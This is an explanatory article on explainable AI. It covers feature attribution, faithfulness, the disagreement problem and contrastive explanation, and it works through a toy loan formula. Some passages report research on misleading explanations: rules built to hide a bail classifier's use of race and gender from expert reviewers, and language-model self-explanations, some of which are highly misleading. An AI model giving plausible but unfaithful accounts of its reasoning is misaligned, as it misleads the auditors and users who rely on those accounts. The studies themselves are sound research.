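# What Explanations of Machine Learning Models Should Achieve for the People Who Receive Them

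## What does it mean to explain a machine learning model, and to whom?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that tries to make the outputs of machine learning models understandable to people. Banks use such models to decide on credit, hospitals to assess patients, and courts to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant. The people who make these decisions and the people affected by them often want to know why a model gave its answer. Researchers have produced many techniques for telling them, but they agree much less on what a good explanation is. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, call the problem ill-defined because the answer depends on the recipient, the recipient's goal and the circumstances.

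Research on explaining machine learning models focuses heavily on technique. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 617 papers on explainability from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined any objective for explanations and 11% included a user study. A language model classified the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' in 88% of a small sample, so the figures are approximate, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much.

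### Trained models and why large ones are opaque

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Developers choose the function's general form, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of past examples. A lender could train a model on old loans to predict repayment (the output) from each borrower's circumstances (the input), and then use it to score new applicants.

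An invented lender shows the idea at its smallest. Its model has three inputs:

Score = 0.5 × income − debt + 2 × years in job

Income and debt are in thousands of euros, and the lender approves any application that scores at least 20. Anna has an income of 40, a debt of 14 and 3 years in her job. Her score is 0.5 × 40 − 14 + 2 × 3 = 12, eight points short, so the lender refuses her. This toy model is deliberately transparent, so that anyone can check an explanation of Anna's refusal against the formula.

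Nobody can do this with a large model. A deep neural network passes its input through many successive layers of arithmetic and may contain billions of weights. Its owner can print every weight, but unlike the 2 in front of "years in job", a single weight seldom has a meaning of its own, and no person can follow the whole calculation. This kind of opacity differs from secrecy. If the lender had kept Anna's formula secret, disclosing it would solve the problem, but publishing a neural network's weights would hardly help Anna or the lender understand its decisions.

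Opacity also depends on who is looking. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines a black box relative to its observers, so the same model may be opaque to its developers, to experts in the field where it is used, or to people with neither kind of training. Even the toy formula is partly opaque to an applicant who has never seen a weighted sum.

### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

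One response to opacity is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its decision logic directly, as with Anna's lender. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer such models wherever feasible, but they add that many modern systems, including large language models, have no known interpretable form.

For those systems people mostly use post hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account of the model's behaviour after training. The most common kind is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output, usually by testing how the output responds to changes in the inputs. Moshkovitz and colleagues questioned 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and 70.6% reported using feature attribution. A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the output.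 Other methods analyse a network's internal computations. An explanation is local if it covers a single output, such as Anna's refusal, and global if it covers the model's behaviour as a whole.

Martens and colleagues find it ironic that this arrangement uses a second complicated algorithm to explain the first. One system now produces the decision and another produces the explanation, and the two can conflict. This cannot happen with the toy lender, because the same formula produces both.

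However, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat the label "interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other. Their example is attention, a component of language-processing networks that weighs parts of the input against one another. Some researchers had read those weights as a built-in explanation of the output, but later work cast doubt on whether they reflect how the network produces that output.

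### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Suppose the lender writes to Anna that it refused her because of her short credit history. This explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because the formula doesn't use credit history. A letter that showed the sum and its result of 12 would be entirely faithful, but Anna might still find it baffling.

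Anna could catch the false letter because she can look up the formula. With an opaque model the recipient has no such check, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. When researchers ask people to rate faithfulness, they rate plausibility instead.

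In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed in an experiment that an explanation can increase people's trust in a model while hiding what the model relies on. They built a classifier for bail decisions that used defendants' race and gender to label them "risky" or "not risky". They then generated an explanation of it, a short set of if-then rules that had to leave out race and gender and include features users would expect, such as previous jail time. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw this explanation than when they saw the classifier itself.

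The misleading rules could mislead even while matching the classifier's outputs. Many explanation methods aim for fidelity, which for a simple classifier is the share of cases where the explanation, used as a model itself, gives the same answer as the original. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead, because features can be correlated. Suppose every applicant to the toy lender had started work at 25 and had never changed employer. Years in job would then equal age minus 25, and the formula 0.5 × income − debt + 2 × (age − 25) would reproduce every score exactly. An explanation based on this formula would describe a lender that rewards age, though age is not an input to the real model. The rules in the bail experiment instead hid a feature that the model did use.

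A faithful explanation is still limited, because it describes the model and not the world. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The formula answers Anna's first question completely but doesn't answer the second, because years in a job may be only a convenient proxy for steady earnings, and a poor one in her case. If the model's reasons are bad, a faithful explanation will repeat them, which is what someone looking for the model's faults needs.

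Post hoc explanations can hardly be perfectly faithful, because they simplify the model and so will depart from it for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and measuring it for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, to judge whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use.

Language models, which can write explanations of their own answers, show why the degree matters. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two recent studies in which people often found such self-explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. On average, a model's self-explanations helped other models predict what it would do. About 7% of the explanations from frontier models were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor model was wrong after reading them,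 compared with about 15% for two very small models. A researcher studying a model's general behaviour may find a 7% rate tolerable, but it is harder to accept for someone who has only one explanation and cannot tell whether it is highly misleading.

### The audiences and what they want to do

An explanation's audience determines what it needs to be faithful about, and how faithful it needs to be. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) derives four audiences from a review of legal requirements: data science teams, the human operators of a system, the people affected by its decisions, and the regulators, judges or auditors who examine it. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) identifies nearly the same four by asking what people know and what they are trying to achieve. A fifth audience is lay users who have no decision to dispute yet. *Information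 That Matters* (2024) asked such users, AI novices whom an automated decision system might one day affect, what they would need to know before deciding whether to adopt it.

| Audience | At the toy lender | What the person wants to do |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | The loan officer who sees the score | Judge whether to follow the score in this case |
| Person affected | Anna | Understand the refusal, challenge it, or do better next time |
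| Lay user | Someone wondering whether to apply to this lender at all | Decide whether to use the system |
| Developer | The engineer who trained the model | Find faults and fix them |
| Auditor | A regulator, judge or compliance officer | Check, usually afterwards, whether the decisions were fair and lawful |

These people differ in what they know as much as in what they want. In Dhar and colleagues' scheme, developers know a lot about machine learning but little about the field where the model is used. Decision-makers such as doctors and bankers know a lot about the field but little about machine learning, and the people affected typically know little about either. The categories are loose because one person can hold several roles, as when a developer takes part in an audit. Needs also change within a role. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor using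 a tool that assesses patients' risk. The doctor wants an overview of the system when first learning to use it, and the reasoning behind a particular score when treating a patient.

An explanation that suits one person may be worthless to another. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) contrasts a developer, who wants to know how a system interpreted its inputs so as to refine it, with a court, which wants to know who is responsible for damage to property. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues describe a problem that arises when engineers hand over their work. The engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained the model, but the list doesn't tell the decision-makers what they want to know: why one variable counts for more than another, what would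 happen to the prediction if they intervened, and whether they can rely on the data.

The audiences can also have opposed interests. Martens and colleagues describe a bank that tells a rejected applicant what income would have been enough. The applicant can act on this, but the bank has revealed a threshold that it considers proprietary. In a worse case they describe, the bank cites income, time in the job and the size of the loan, but withholds an equally true explanation, that changing only the applicant's gender would have turned the refusal into an approval. An auditor would need that second explanation, as would an applicant who wanted to contest the decision. The law partly determines what such people are entitled to hear.

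### Trust as an aim of the field

AI researchers wanted systems to explain themselves long before the current models. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, had an explanation component. Such early systems drew logical inferences over symbols that people could more or less read, so they could print a trace of their steps. But the traces often disappointed. Gunning and Aha point out in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. Later machine learning systems performed better but did not produce a readable trace.

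In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals to deal with the result. The announcement, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), aimed to enable end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The explanations were meant for people who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether a flagged item deserves further work. The four-year programme began in May 2017 with eleven teams building explainable systems and one studying the psychology of explanation. According to Gunning and Aha, the programme was to judge explanations by their effect on users: their satisfaction, their task performance, the accuracy of their mental model (the working picture of a system that a person uses to predict it), and whether they trusted the system appropriately.

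The word "appropriately" matters in that goal because an explanation can change whether a user trusts a system without changing whether the system is trustworthy. Lakkaraju and Bastani make this distinction formal. Let O(E) be 1 if a user trusts the model after seeing explanation E, and 0 otherwise. Let O*(B) be 1 if the model B is in fact trustworthy, and 0 otherwise. The explanation is misleading whenever the two values differ. This covers users who trust a bad model, as in the bail experiment, and users who distrust a good model because it was explained badly. The definition does not include a way to establish O*(B). In the experiment, the researchers showed experts the classifier itself and asked whether they trusted it. This was possible only because the classifier, like the toy lender, was simple enough to read.

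Outside the laboratory, people tend to drop the qualifier. The first purpose Martens and colleagues list for explanations is to make people more likely to accept and adopt a system. An explanation that raised trust in every model, good or bad, would serve that purpose well. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 58.8% of respondents named enhancing trust as a goal of their explanations, and 23.5% said they had either not evaluated whether the explanations were faithful or had assumed they were.

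## Why is a ranking of input features not enough?

There are many methods for attributing a model's output to its input features. Moshkovitz and colleagues counted 16 among the 34 people they surveyed. Some critics complain that the resulting scores may misdescribe the model, and others that the scores may describe it correctly without telling people what they wanted to know. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish failures of the system from failures that arise when users interpret its explanations. They argue that developers should check faithfulness first, since they can do so without involving users.

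### How LIME and SHAP produce scores

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", approximates a complicated model near one input with a simple weighted sum. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for a text or an image roughly as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
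2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks the more it differs from the original.
5. Choose a small number of parts and fit a weighted sum that predicts the recorded outputs from which of those parts are present, counting the copies nearest the original most.

The weights in the fitted sum are the scores. A large positive score for a word means the output tends to fall when the word is missing. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no weighted sum will be faithful if the model behaves very irregularly even close to the input. The choice of parts also matters. If a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no selection of patches will reveal that it relies on the sepia tone.

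SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, takes its scores from game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members according to what each one adds. In SHAP the features are the team and the model's output is the winnings. For a model with M features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

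Here S is a set of features, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The last bracket is the change in expected output when feature i also becomes known. The fraction in front makes the sum an average over every order in which the features could become known.

The toy lender's decision shows how this works. Count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and compare Anna with a single imaginary applicant who has the average income (44), debt (8) and years in job (5). That applicant scores 24 and gets the loan. Now replace the average values with Anna's, one at a time. Her debt alone lowers the score to 18, which means refusal. Her income alone lowers it to 22 and her years alone to 20, and both still mean approval, but together they lower it to 18. For debt, the formula gives

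⅓ × (0 − 1) + ⅙ × (0 − 1) + ⅙ × (0 − 1) + ⅓ × (0 − 0) = −⅔

The four terms correspond to knowing none of the other features, income only, years only, and both. Income and years each get a score of −⅙. The three scores add up to −1, the difference between approval and refusal.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing the credit has three properties they consider desirable. Two of these are that the scores add up to the difference between the output and a base value, and that a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof applies once someone has fixed v by deciding what it means for a feature to be unknown, but it doesn't cover how to make that decision.

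### Anna's main reason depends on the comparison

Suppose the lender wants to explain Anna's score of 12 instead of the yes-or-no decision. For a weighted sum with independent features, the order in which features are added no longer matters, and Lundberg and Lee show that each Shapley value is the feature's weight times the difference between the person's value and the average value. The result still depends on which people are included in the average.

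| Anna compared with | Reference score | Income | Debt | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant (44, 8, 5) | 24 | −2 | −6 | −4 | −12 |
| The average approved applicant (60, 10, 5) | 30 | −10 | −4 | −4 | −18 |

Debt is the main reason for Anna's low score in the first row, and income is the main reason in the second. Nothing about Anna or the model has changed, and both rows are arithmetically correct. A letter that gave her debt as the main reason would be faithful to the model, but only relative to a comparison it didn't mention.

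Neither row shows Anna what she could do to get the loan. If she paid off enough debt to match the average applicant, she would remove the "main reason" entirely but still score only 18, two points short. The scores don't show the threshold or distinguish debts, which she can repay, from years, which she can only wait for. They can also hide a way to improve, because an applicant with exactly average debt gets a debt score of zero even though every thousand euros repaid would add a point.

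When features are related, their scores also depend on how SHAP fills in the unknown ones. In the earlier case where every applicant started work at 25 and never changed employer, Anna's age reveals her years in job. If the lender's form also records age, one version of SHAP fills in the unknown features independently of the known ones, and gives age a score of zero and years in job −4. Another version fills them in with values that fit the known ones, and gives each of the two −2. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree only when features are independent. The first follows what the formula computes, while the second also reflects what one feature reveals about another, so an auditor who saw only the second list might wrongly conclude that the formula uses age.

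### Do saliency maps depend on the model?

Anna's scores correctly answer certain questions, but those may not be the ones she asked. A more basic problem with some attribution methods is that their output barely depends on the model. The best-known evidence is about saliency maps, which show a score for each pixel of an image as a heat map.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests. In the first, they replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared its saliency maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

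Randomising the network's weights changed the plain gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. It also changed GradCAM's map, which is computed from one of the network's late layers. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the positive and negative signs no longer matched the original.

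Adebayo and colleagues explain this by comparing the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained model. An edge detector outlines the bird whatever the classifier does. Someone who sees the outline may think the classifier recognised the bird for the right reasons, so the map is plausible but not faithful.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later qualified this result, finding that the test's outcome depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. Passing shows only that a map depends on the model's weights, not that it represents them correctly. Researchers still use the test for this limited purpose. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image classifier.

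Scores for tabular data can also shift for reasons that have little to do with the prediction. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports how SHAP and LIME scores for 120 inputs changed when numerical features were grouped into bins, as a lender might group incomes into bands. With three bins, the median shift in SHAP scores was about 5% of the total attribution, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking. With five or more bins, the shift in LIME scores was no larger than the difference between two runs of LIME on the same input. The top of the ranking never changed, which is reassuring for someone who reads only the first three features, but an applicant should not attach meaning to a swap between the fourth and fifth reasons.

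### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods often rank the features differently for the same output. For Anna's score, the gradient is the formula's weights: 0.5 for income, −1 for debt and 2 for years in job. Each weight is how much her score would change with one more unit of that feature, and years ranks first. Another common method multiplies the gradient by the input, which gives 20, −14 and 6, so income ranks first. This method compares Anna with someone who has no income, no debt and no time in the job. SHAP compares her with the average applicant and gives −2, −6 and −4, so debt ranks first. All three methods describe the formula correctly.

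Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods disagree. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, and 24 of them thought the raw numbers were not comparable across methods. The researchers turned these concerns into six measures of agreement and applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets.

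The methods often disagreed about how to rank features. For a network that predicted defendants' risk of reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for several defendants, so features that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole patches, but the correlation was only 0.001 between two gradient methods that scored single pixels.

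Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Much of this disagreement arises because the methods calculate different quantities, as they do for Anna. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is correct usually makes no sense, because the answer depends on which mathematical assumptions one prefers. They propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report those assumptions, including the reference point. Such a report would let a specialist see why two rankings differ, but it would not help a loan officer who doesn't know which comparison suits the decision.

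Other papers try to reduce the disagreement or use it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This removes the practitioner's dilemma by changing the model, but the methods can agree and still be wrong. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between SHAP and LIME as a sign that a result is not an artefact of one technique, and disagreement as a reason to look more closely. This is a sensible way to direct an analyst's attention, provided the two methods don't make the same errors.

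Explanations can also disagree when the method stays the same and the model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that different types of model can make the same predictions but have different SHAP scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit for strongly correlated features. For example, the formulas based on years in job and on age give identical scores when everyone started work at 25, but a faithful ranking puts whichever feature the formula uses above the other. No single ranking of all the features can be faithful to both formulas, so a faithful ranking has to change when the lender swaps one for the other. A lender that retrains its model every month could therefore give two similar applicants different reasons, both faithful, without any change in whom it approves.

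### What the impossibility theorem proves

An attribution can be calculated perfectly and still give no information about how the model would respond to a change in its input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) for methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference group. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

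A variation on the toy lender shows the idea behind the proof. Anna's income of 40 contributes 20 points to her score, and the average income of 44 would contribute 22. Linearity allows income to be considered alone, and completeness then requires its feature score to be 20 − 22 = −2. Now suppose a second lender uses the same formula except for incomes near Anna's, where the points fall from 20 at an income of 40 to 19 at 42, then rise to 22 at 44. Every complete and linear method still gives income −2 and produces the same feature scores for both lenders, even though earning 2 more would help Anna with the first lender and hurt her with the second.

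The general theorem concerns someone who wants to tell two such behaviours apart using only the attribution. It measures success by sensitivity and specificity, the rates at which the person correctly recognises each behaviour, taken for the least favourable model. For any rule the person might use,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing at random achieves equality, so no rule can guarantee a better result than guessing. The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the person's value, that the reference group includes values outside the range of interest, and that the possible models can bend as the second lender's does, which neural networks of reasonable size can.

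The theorem has limits that summaries can omit. It does not prove that every attribution is wrong, or that methods must disagree, as Sarpong and Commey's survey suggests. Bilodeau and colleagues construct models for which all complete and linear methods give the feature in question the same misleading score, so two such methods could agree and the user would still have to guess. The theorem doesn't cover LIME or the plain gradient, which does show the effect of very small changes. It also excludes linear models. Anyone who knows that the lender uses a weighted sum can recover the weight of −1 by dividing Anna's debt score of −6 by the 6 thousand euros that separate her from the average.

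The proof covers only the worst case, so the researchers also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and checked whether attribution methods could be used to predict if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

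However, the experiment on raising or lowering a feature used the crude rule that a high score means "raise this feature". That rule fails even for Anna's transparent formula. Her debt and her years in her job both have negative scores, but she should lower her debt and increase her years in the job. Some of the poor results may therefore reflect how people read the scores as well as what the scores contain. The crude reading is still worth testing because people use it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival.

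The researchers propose testing the model directly. To find out whether a higher income would help Anna, the lender can change the income and run the model again. This takes many runs when many features can change together. For ten features, the researchers estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's sensitivity to small changes more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided its output cannot change too abruptly.

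### Where attribution is useful

Attribution can help developers find faults. Even Afroogh and colleagues, who want the field to stop trying to explain black boxes, describe the field's tools as useful for debugging. A developer can treat a score as a clue and test it, but Anna receives a letter and cannot access the model.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this use of LIME on a deliberately flawed classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies with 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After LIME highlighted the parts of the images behind each prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times and there was no comparison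 group, so a second look at the pictures may account for part of the change.

They also measured the benefit on new data. A classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was 94% accurate on test data from the same collection but only 57.3% accurate on a new set of web pages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning then marked words in the explanations that they considered irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. Each sequence of workers took about 11 minutes in total to complete three rounds, after which the classifiers were much more accurate on the web pages.

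In both experiments, people could recognise the fault immediately because they already knew that snow doesn't make a dog a wolf. A loan officer looking at Anna's scores can't recognise a fault as easily, because income, debt and years in job are all reasonable things for a lender to consider. Separate experiments are needed to test whether attributions improve the decisions of people in that position.

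Attribution also works well when the question contains a comparison. If the loan officer asks which of Anna's circumstances separate her most from the customers the lender usually approves, the second row of her scores gives an exact answer: income accounts for 10 of the 18 points. A developer who wants to know why Anna scored below the typical applicant needs the first row instead. In both cases the person asking has to choose the reference group, and anyone who reads the scores needs to know which group they chose.

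## What do people want when they ask why?

The main reason for Anna's low score depended on whom the lender compared her with. Everyday explanations also depend on comparisons, which people usually make without noticing. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) reviewed decades of research on explanation in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science for AI researchers, starting from more than 250 publications. He drew four conclusions. People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else. They expect to hear one or two causes, selected from many. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. Explanation is also social, so a good explanation depends on what the listener already believes.

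Miller thought that AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about explanation. To check, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, reviewed the reading list of a workshop on the subject. Of the 17 papers they considered on topic, 11 cited no experimental research on how people explain things, and only one based its method on such research. The scan was quick and the list short, but the later survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests that researchers still seldom consult the people who receive explanations. Miller and colleagues argue that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will make sense to others.

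### The comparison inside the question

The philosopher Peter Lipton called the event someone asks about the "fact" and the alternative they have in mind the "foil". A why-question has the form "why P rather than Q?", even when the speaker leaves Q out. In one of Miller's examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the questioner expected her to leave the door closed, but a poor one if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well. Under Lipton's rule, a good answer cites something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the history of the foil.

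Two more applicants show how this works at the toy lender, which approves scores of at least 20.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Years in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40 | 14 | 3 | 12 | Refused |
| Ben | 40 | 6 | 3 | 20 | Approved |
| Carla | 56 | 14 | 3 | 20 | Approved |

If Anna asks why the lender refused her and approved Ben, the answer is her debt, since they differ in nothing else. If she asks why it refused her and approved Carla, the answer is her income. Both answers are true, but neither answers the other question, because Anna has the same income as Ben and the same debt as Carla. The three years in the job add 6 points to every score in the table, so they belong in neither answer, though a full account of Anna's score would have to include them.

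A contrastive answer is therefore shorter than a full one and requires less knowledge. An engineer who knew only how the formula treats debt could completely answer the question about Ben. The foil also shows which part of the model the person doesn't understand.

Lipton adds that the fact and the foil need largely similar histories. Suppose Anna instead asks about Dan, who has an income of 70, a debt of 25 and 5 years in his job. He also scores 20, but all three of his inputs differ from Anna's. His income gives him 15 points more than Anna and his years in the job give him 4 more, while his larger debt takes away 11. The answer is correct but no longer simple, and Anna would learn more by asking about somebody whose inputs are closer to hers.

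Attribution methods also make comparisons, but the developer or the software's default settings usually set the reference group. The research on foils implies that the person asking should choose it. This is hard when people ask only "why did you refuse me?". Reading the question as "why refused rather than not refused?" doesn't help, because Lipton showed that a proper answer to that would have to list every cause. The psychologist Denis Hilton suggested using the normal case as the foil. Miller applies this to a system that assesses the risk of glaucoma, an eye disease. The system could compare a patient who gets a positive diagnosis with a typical person who doesn't have the disease. For Anna, the lender could use the average approved applicant as the foil, and income would then be the main reason.

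Sometimes the alternative a person has in mind is one the model cannot produce. Anna might ask why the lender refused her instead of offering a smaller loan. The formula can only approve or refuse her application, so examining it would not answer her question, and a member of staff would have to explain the lender's policy.

Naming a foil, the outcome a person expected, does not give a counterfactual explanation because it does not identify a change to the input that would have produced that outcome. A system can also offer a counterfactual without knowing the foil.

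Experiments give the contrastive account some support. Chin-Parker and Cantelon, whose study Miller summarises, asked some people to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a certain category. The people explaining mentioned fewer features and concentrated on those that set the category apart. But some philosophers dispute that every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber argue that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, and then want the unbroken chain of causes behind it. An auditor who asks how the lender reaches its decisions may be asking this kind of question, and needs the formula instead of a comparison with Ben. Designers of explanations can leave the dispute open, since they only need many users to have a foil in mind.

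### Choosing one or two causes

Even a simple event has more causes than people want to hear about. Hilton mapped the causal chain in a few-paragraph story about a fatal car accident and found over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant. People explaining such an accident mention only a few.

When people explain an event, they tend to choose unusual causes. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of faulty seals and because there was oxygen in the atmosphere. Hilton and Slugoski point out that the seals are the better explanation, since oxygen is present at every launch. This is true even though the seals were only the likely cause and the role of oxygen was certain.

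Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied which events people imagine undoing after a fatal car accident. In their story, a teenager under the influence of drugs hits Mr Jones's car with a truck and kills him. In one version Jones had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had left work early. Participants imagined being his relatives and completed a sentence beginning "if only". They changed the route more often if they had read that it was unusual, and the departure time more often if they had read that it was early. When participants imagined being the teenager's relatives instead, they more often changed something the teenager had done. In another experiment, Girotto and colleagues found that people prefer to undo events that somebody could have controlled, such as stopping at a bar, over events like a traffic jam.

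By these standards, a person explaining why Anna was refused would probably mention her debt, because it is well above the average applicant's and she can reduce it. The formula itself gives no reason to cite her debt rather than her income. A system that selects causes as people do therefore needs information from outside the model about what is normal and what the listener can control.

When people explain behaviour, they also separate reasons from mere causes. According to the psychologist Bertram Malle, they explain intentional acts mainly by what the person believed and wanted, and unintentional ones, such as tripping, by causes alone. People readily attribute reasons to things without minds, too. In 1944, Heider and Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions and emotions. Miller infers that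 people will expect AI systems to explain themselves in the same terms. Such explanations suit a robot that plans its actions to reach a goal, because it can cite the goal, but they suit the toy lender badly, because "The system did not believe you would repay" attributes a belief to a weighted sum. The lender's managers did have reasons for setting the threshold at 20, and if Anna is asking about those, only the managers can answer.

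People sometimes prefer an explanation that is less likely to be true. Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who had gained weight and felt tired and sick. Participants preferred a single explanation, that she was pregnant, to a combination of three separate ones. That might be good reasoning, because three causes are usually less likely to occur together than one is to occur alone. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo therefore ran a similar experiment with invented diseases, in which the combination was sometimes more likely. Participants who knew how common each disease was still tended to prefer the single cause unless the combination was much more likely. A system built to match this preference would sometimes give the less probable explanation.

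A short explanation also teaches less about the system. In another study that Miller reviews, Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in how correct they were and how many of the underlying causes they covered. Explanations that were both correct and complete produced the most accurate mental models but took more effort to read. Participants liked correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification. A loan officer who has to predict the model's behaviour every day may want all three of Anna's inputs, even if Anna wants only one.

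### Causes and statistics

Miller gives the example of a student who asks why she got only 50% on an exam. Hearing that most students scored around 50% will not satisfy her. The teacher could give a better answer by explaining why most students did badly, and a better one still by explaining what went wrong in her own exam. Similarly, Anna would learn little from a letter saying that the lender refuses most applicants like her.

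This finding is awkward for machine learning, because models learn statistical associations. The lender can state exactly what caused Anna's refusal: her debt took 14 points off her score. But if she asks why debt should count against her, the lender may only be able to say that past borrowers with large debts repaid less often, which is another statistical generalisation. A causal answer would have to come from knowledge about lending that the model does not contain. Miller accepts that an explanation should be true or at least likely, but argues that this alone won't make it a good one.

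### What the listener already knows

Hilton describes explanation as a conversation. The explainer first works out why something happened, then tells someone else to close a gap in that person's knowledge. The telling follows the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation: say what you have grounds to believe, say as much as the listener needs and no more, keep to the point, and be clear.

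Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people adapt their explanations in this way. Their participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone at school, and then explained the assault to another person. Some learned that this person already knew about George's character, and others that the person knew the circumstances of the fight. Participants tended to mention whichever cause they thought the listener did not know.

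Irrelevant information takes up the listener's time and can also weaken the effect of relevant information. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Adding irrelevant facts about him made the predictions less extreme in both cases. In a later experiment, the effect disappeared when participants learned that the facts had been chosen at random, which suggests that people normally assume they are told things for a reason. An explanation that lists 20 features could likewise make the two that matter seem less important.

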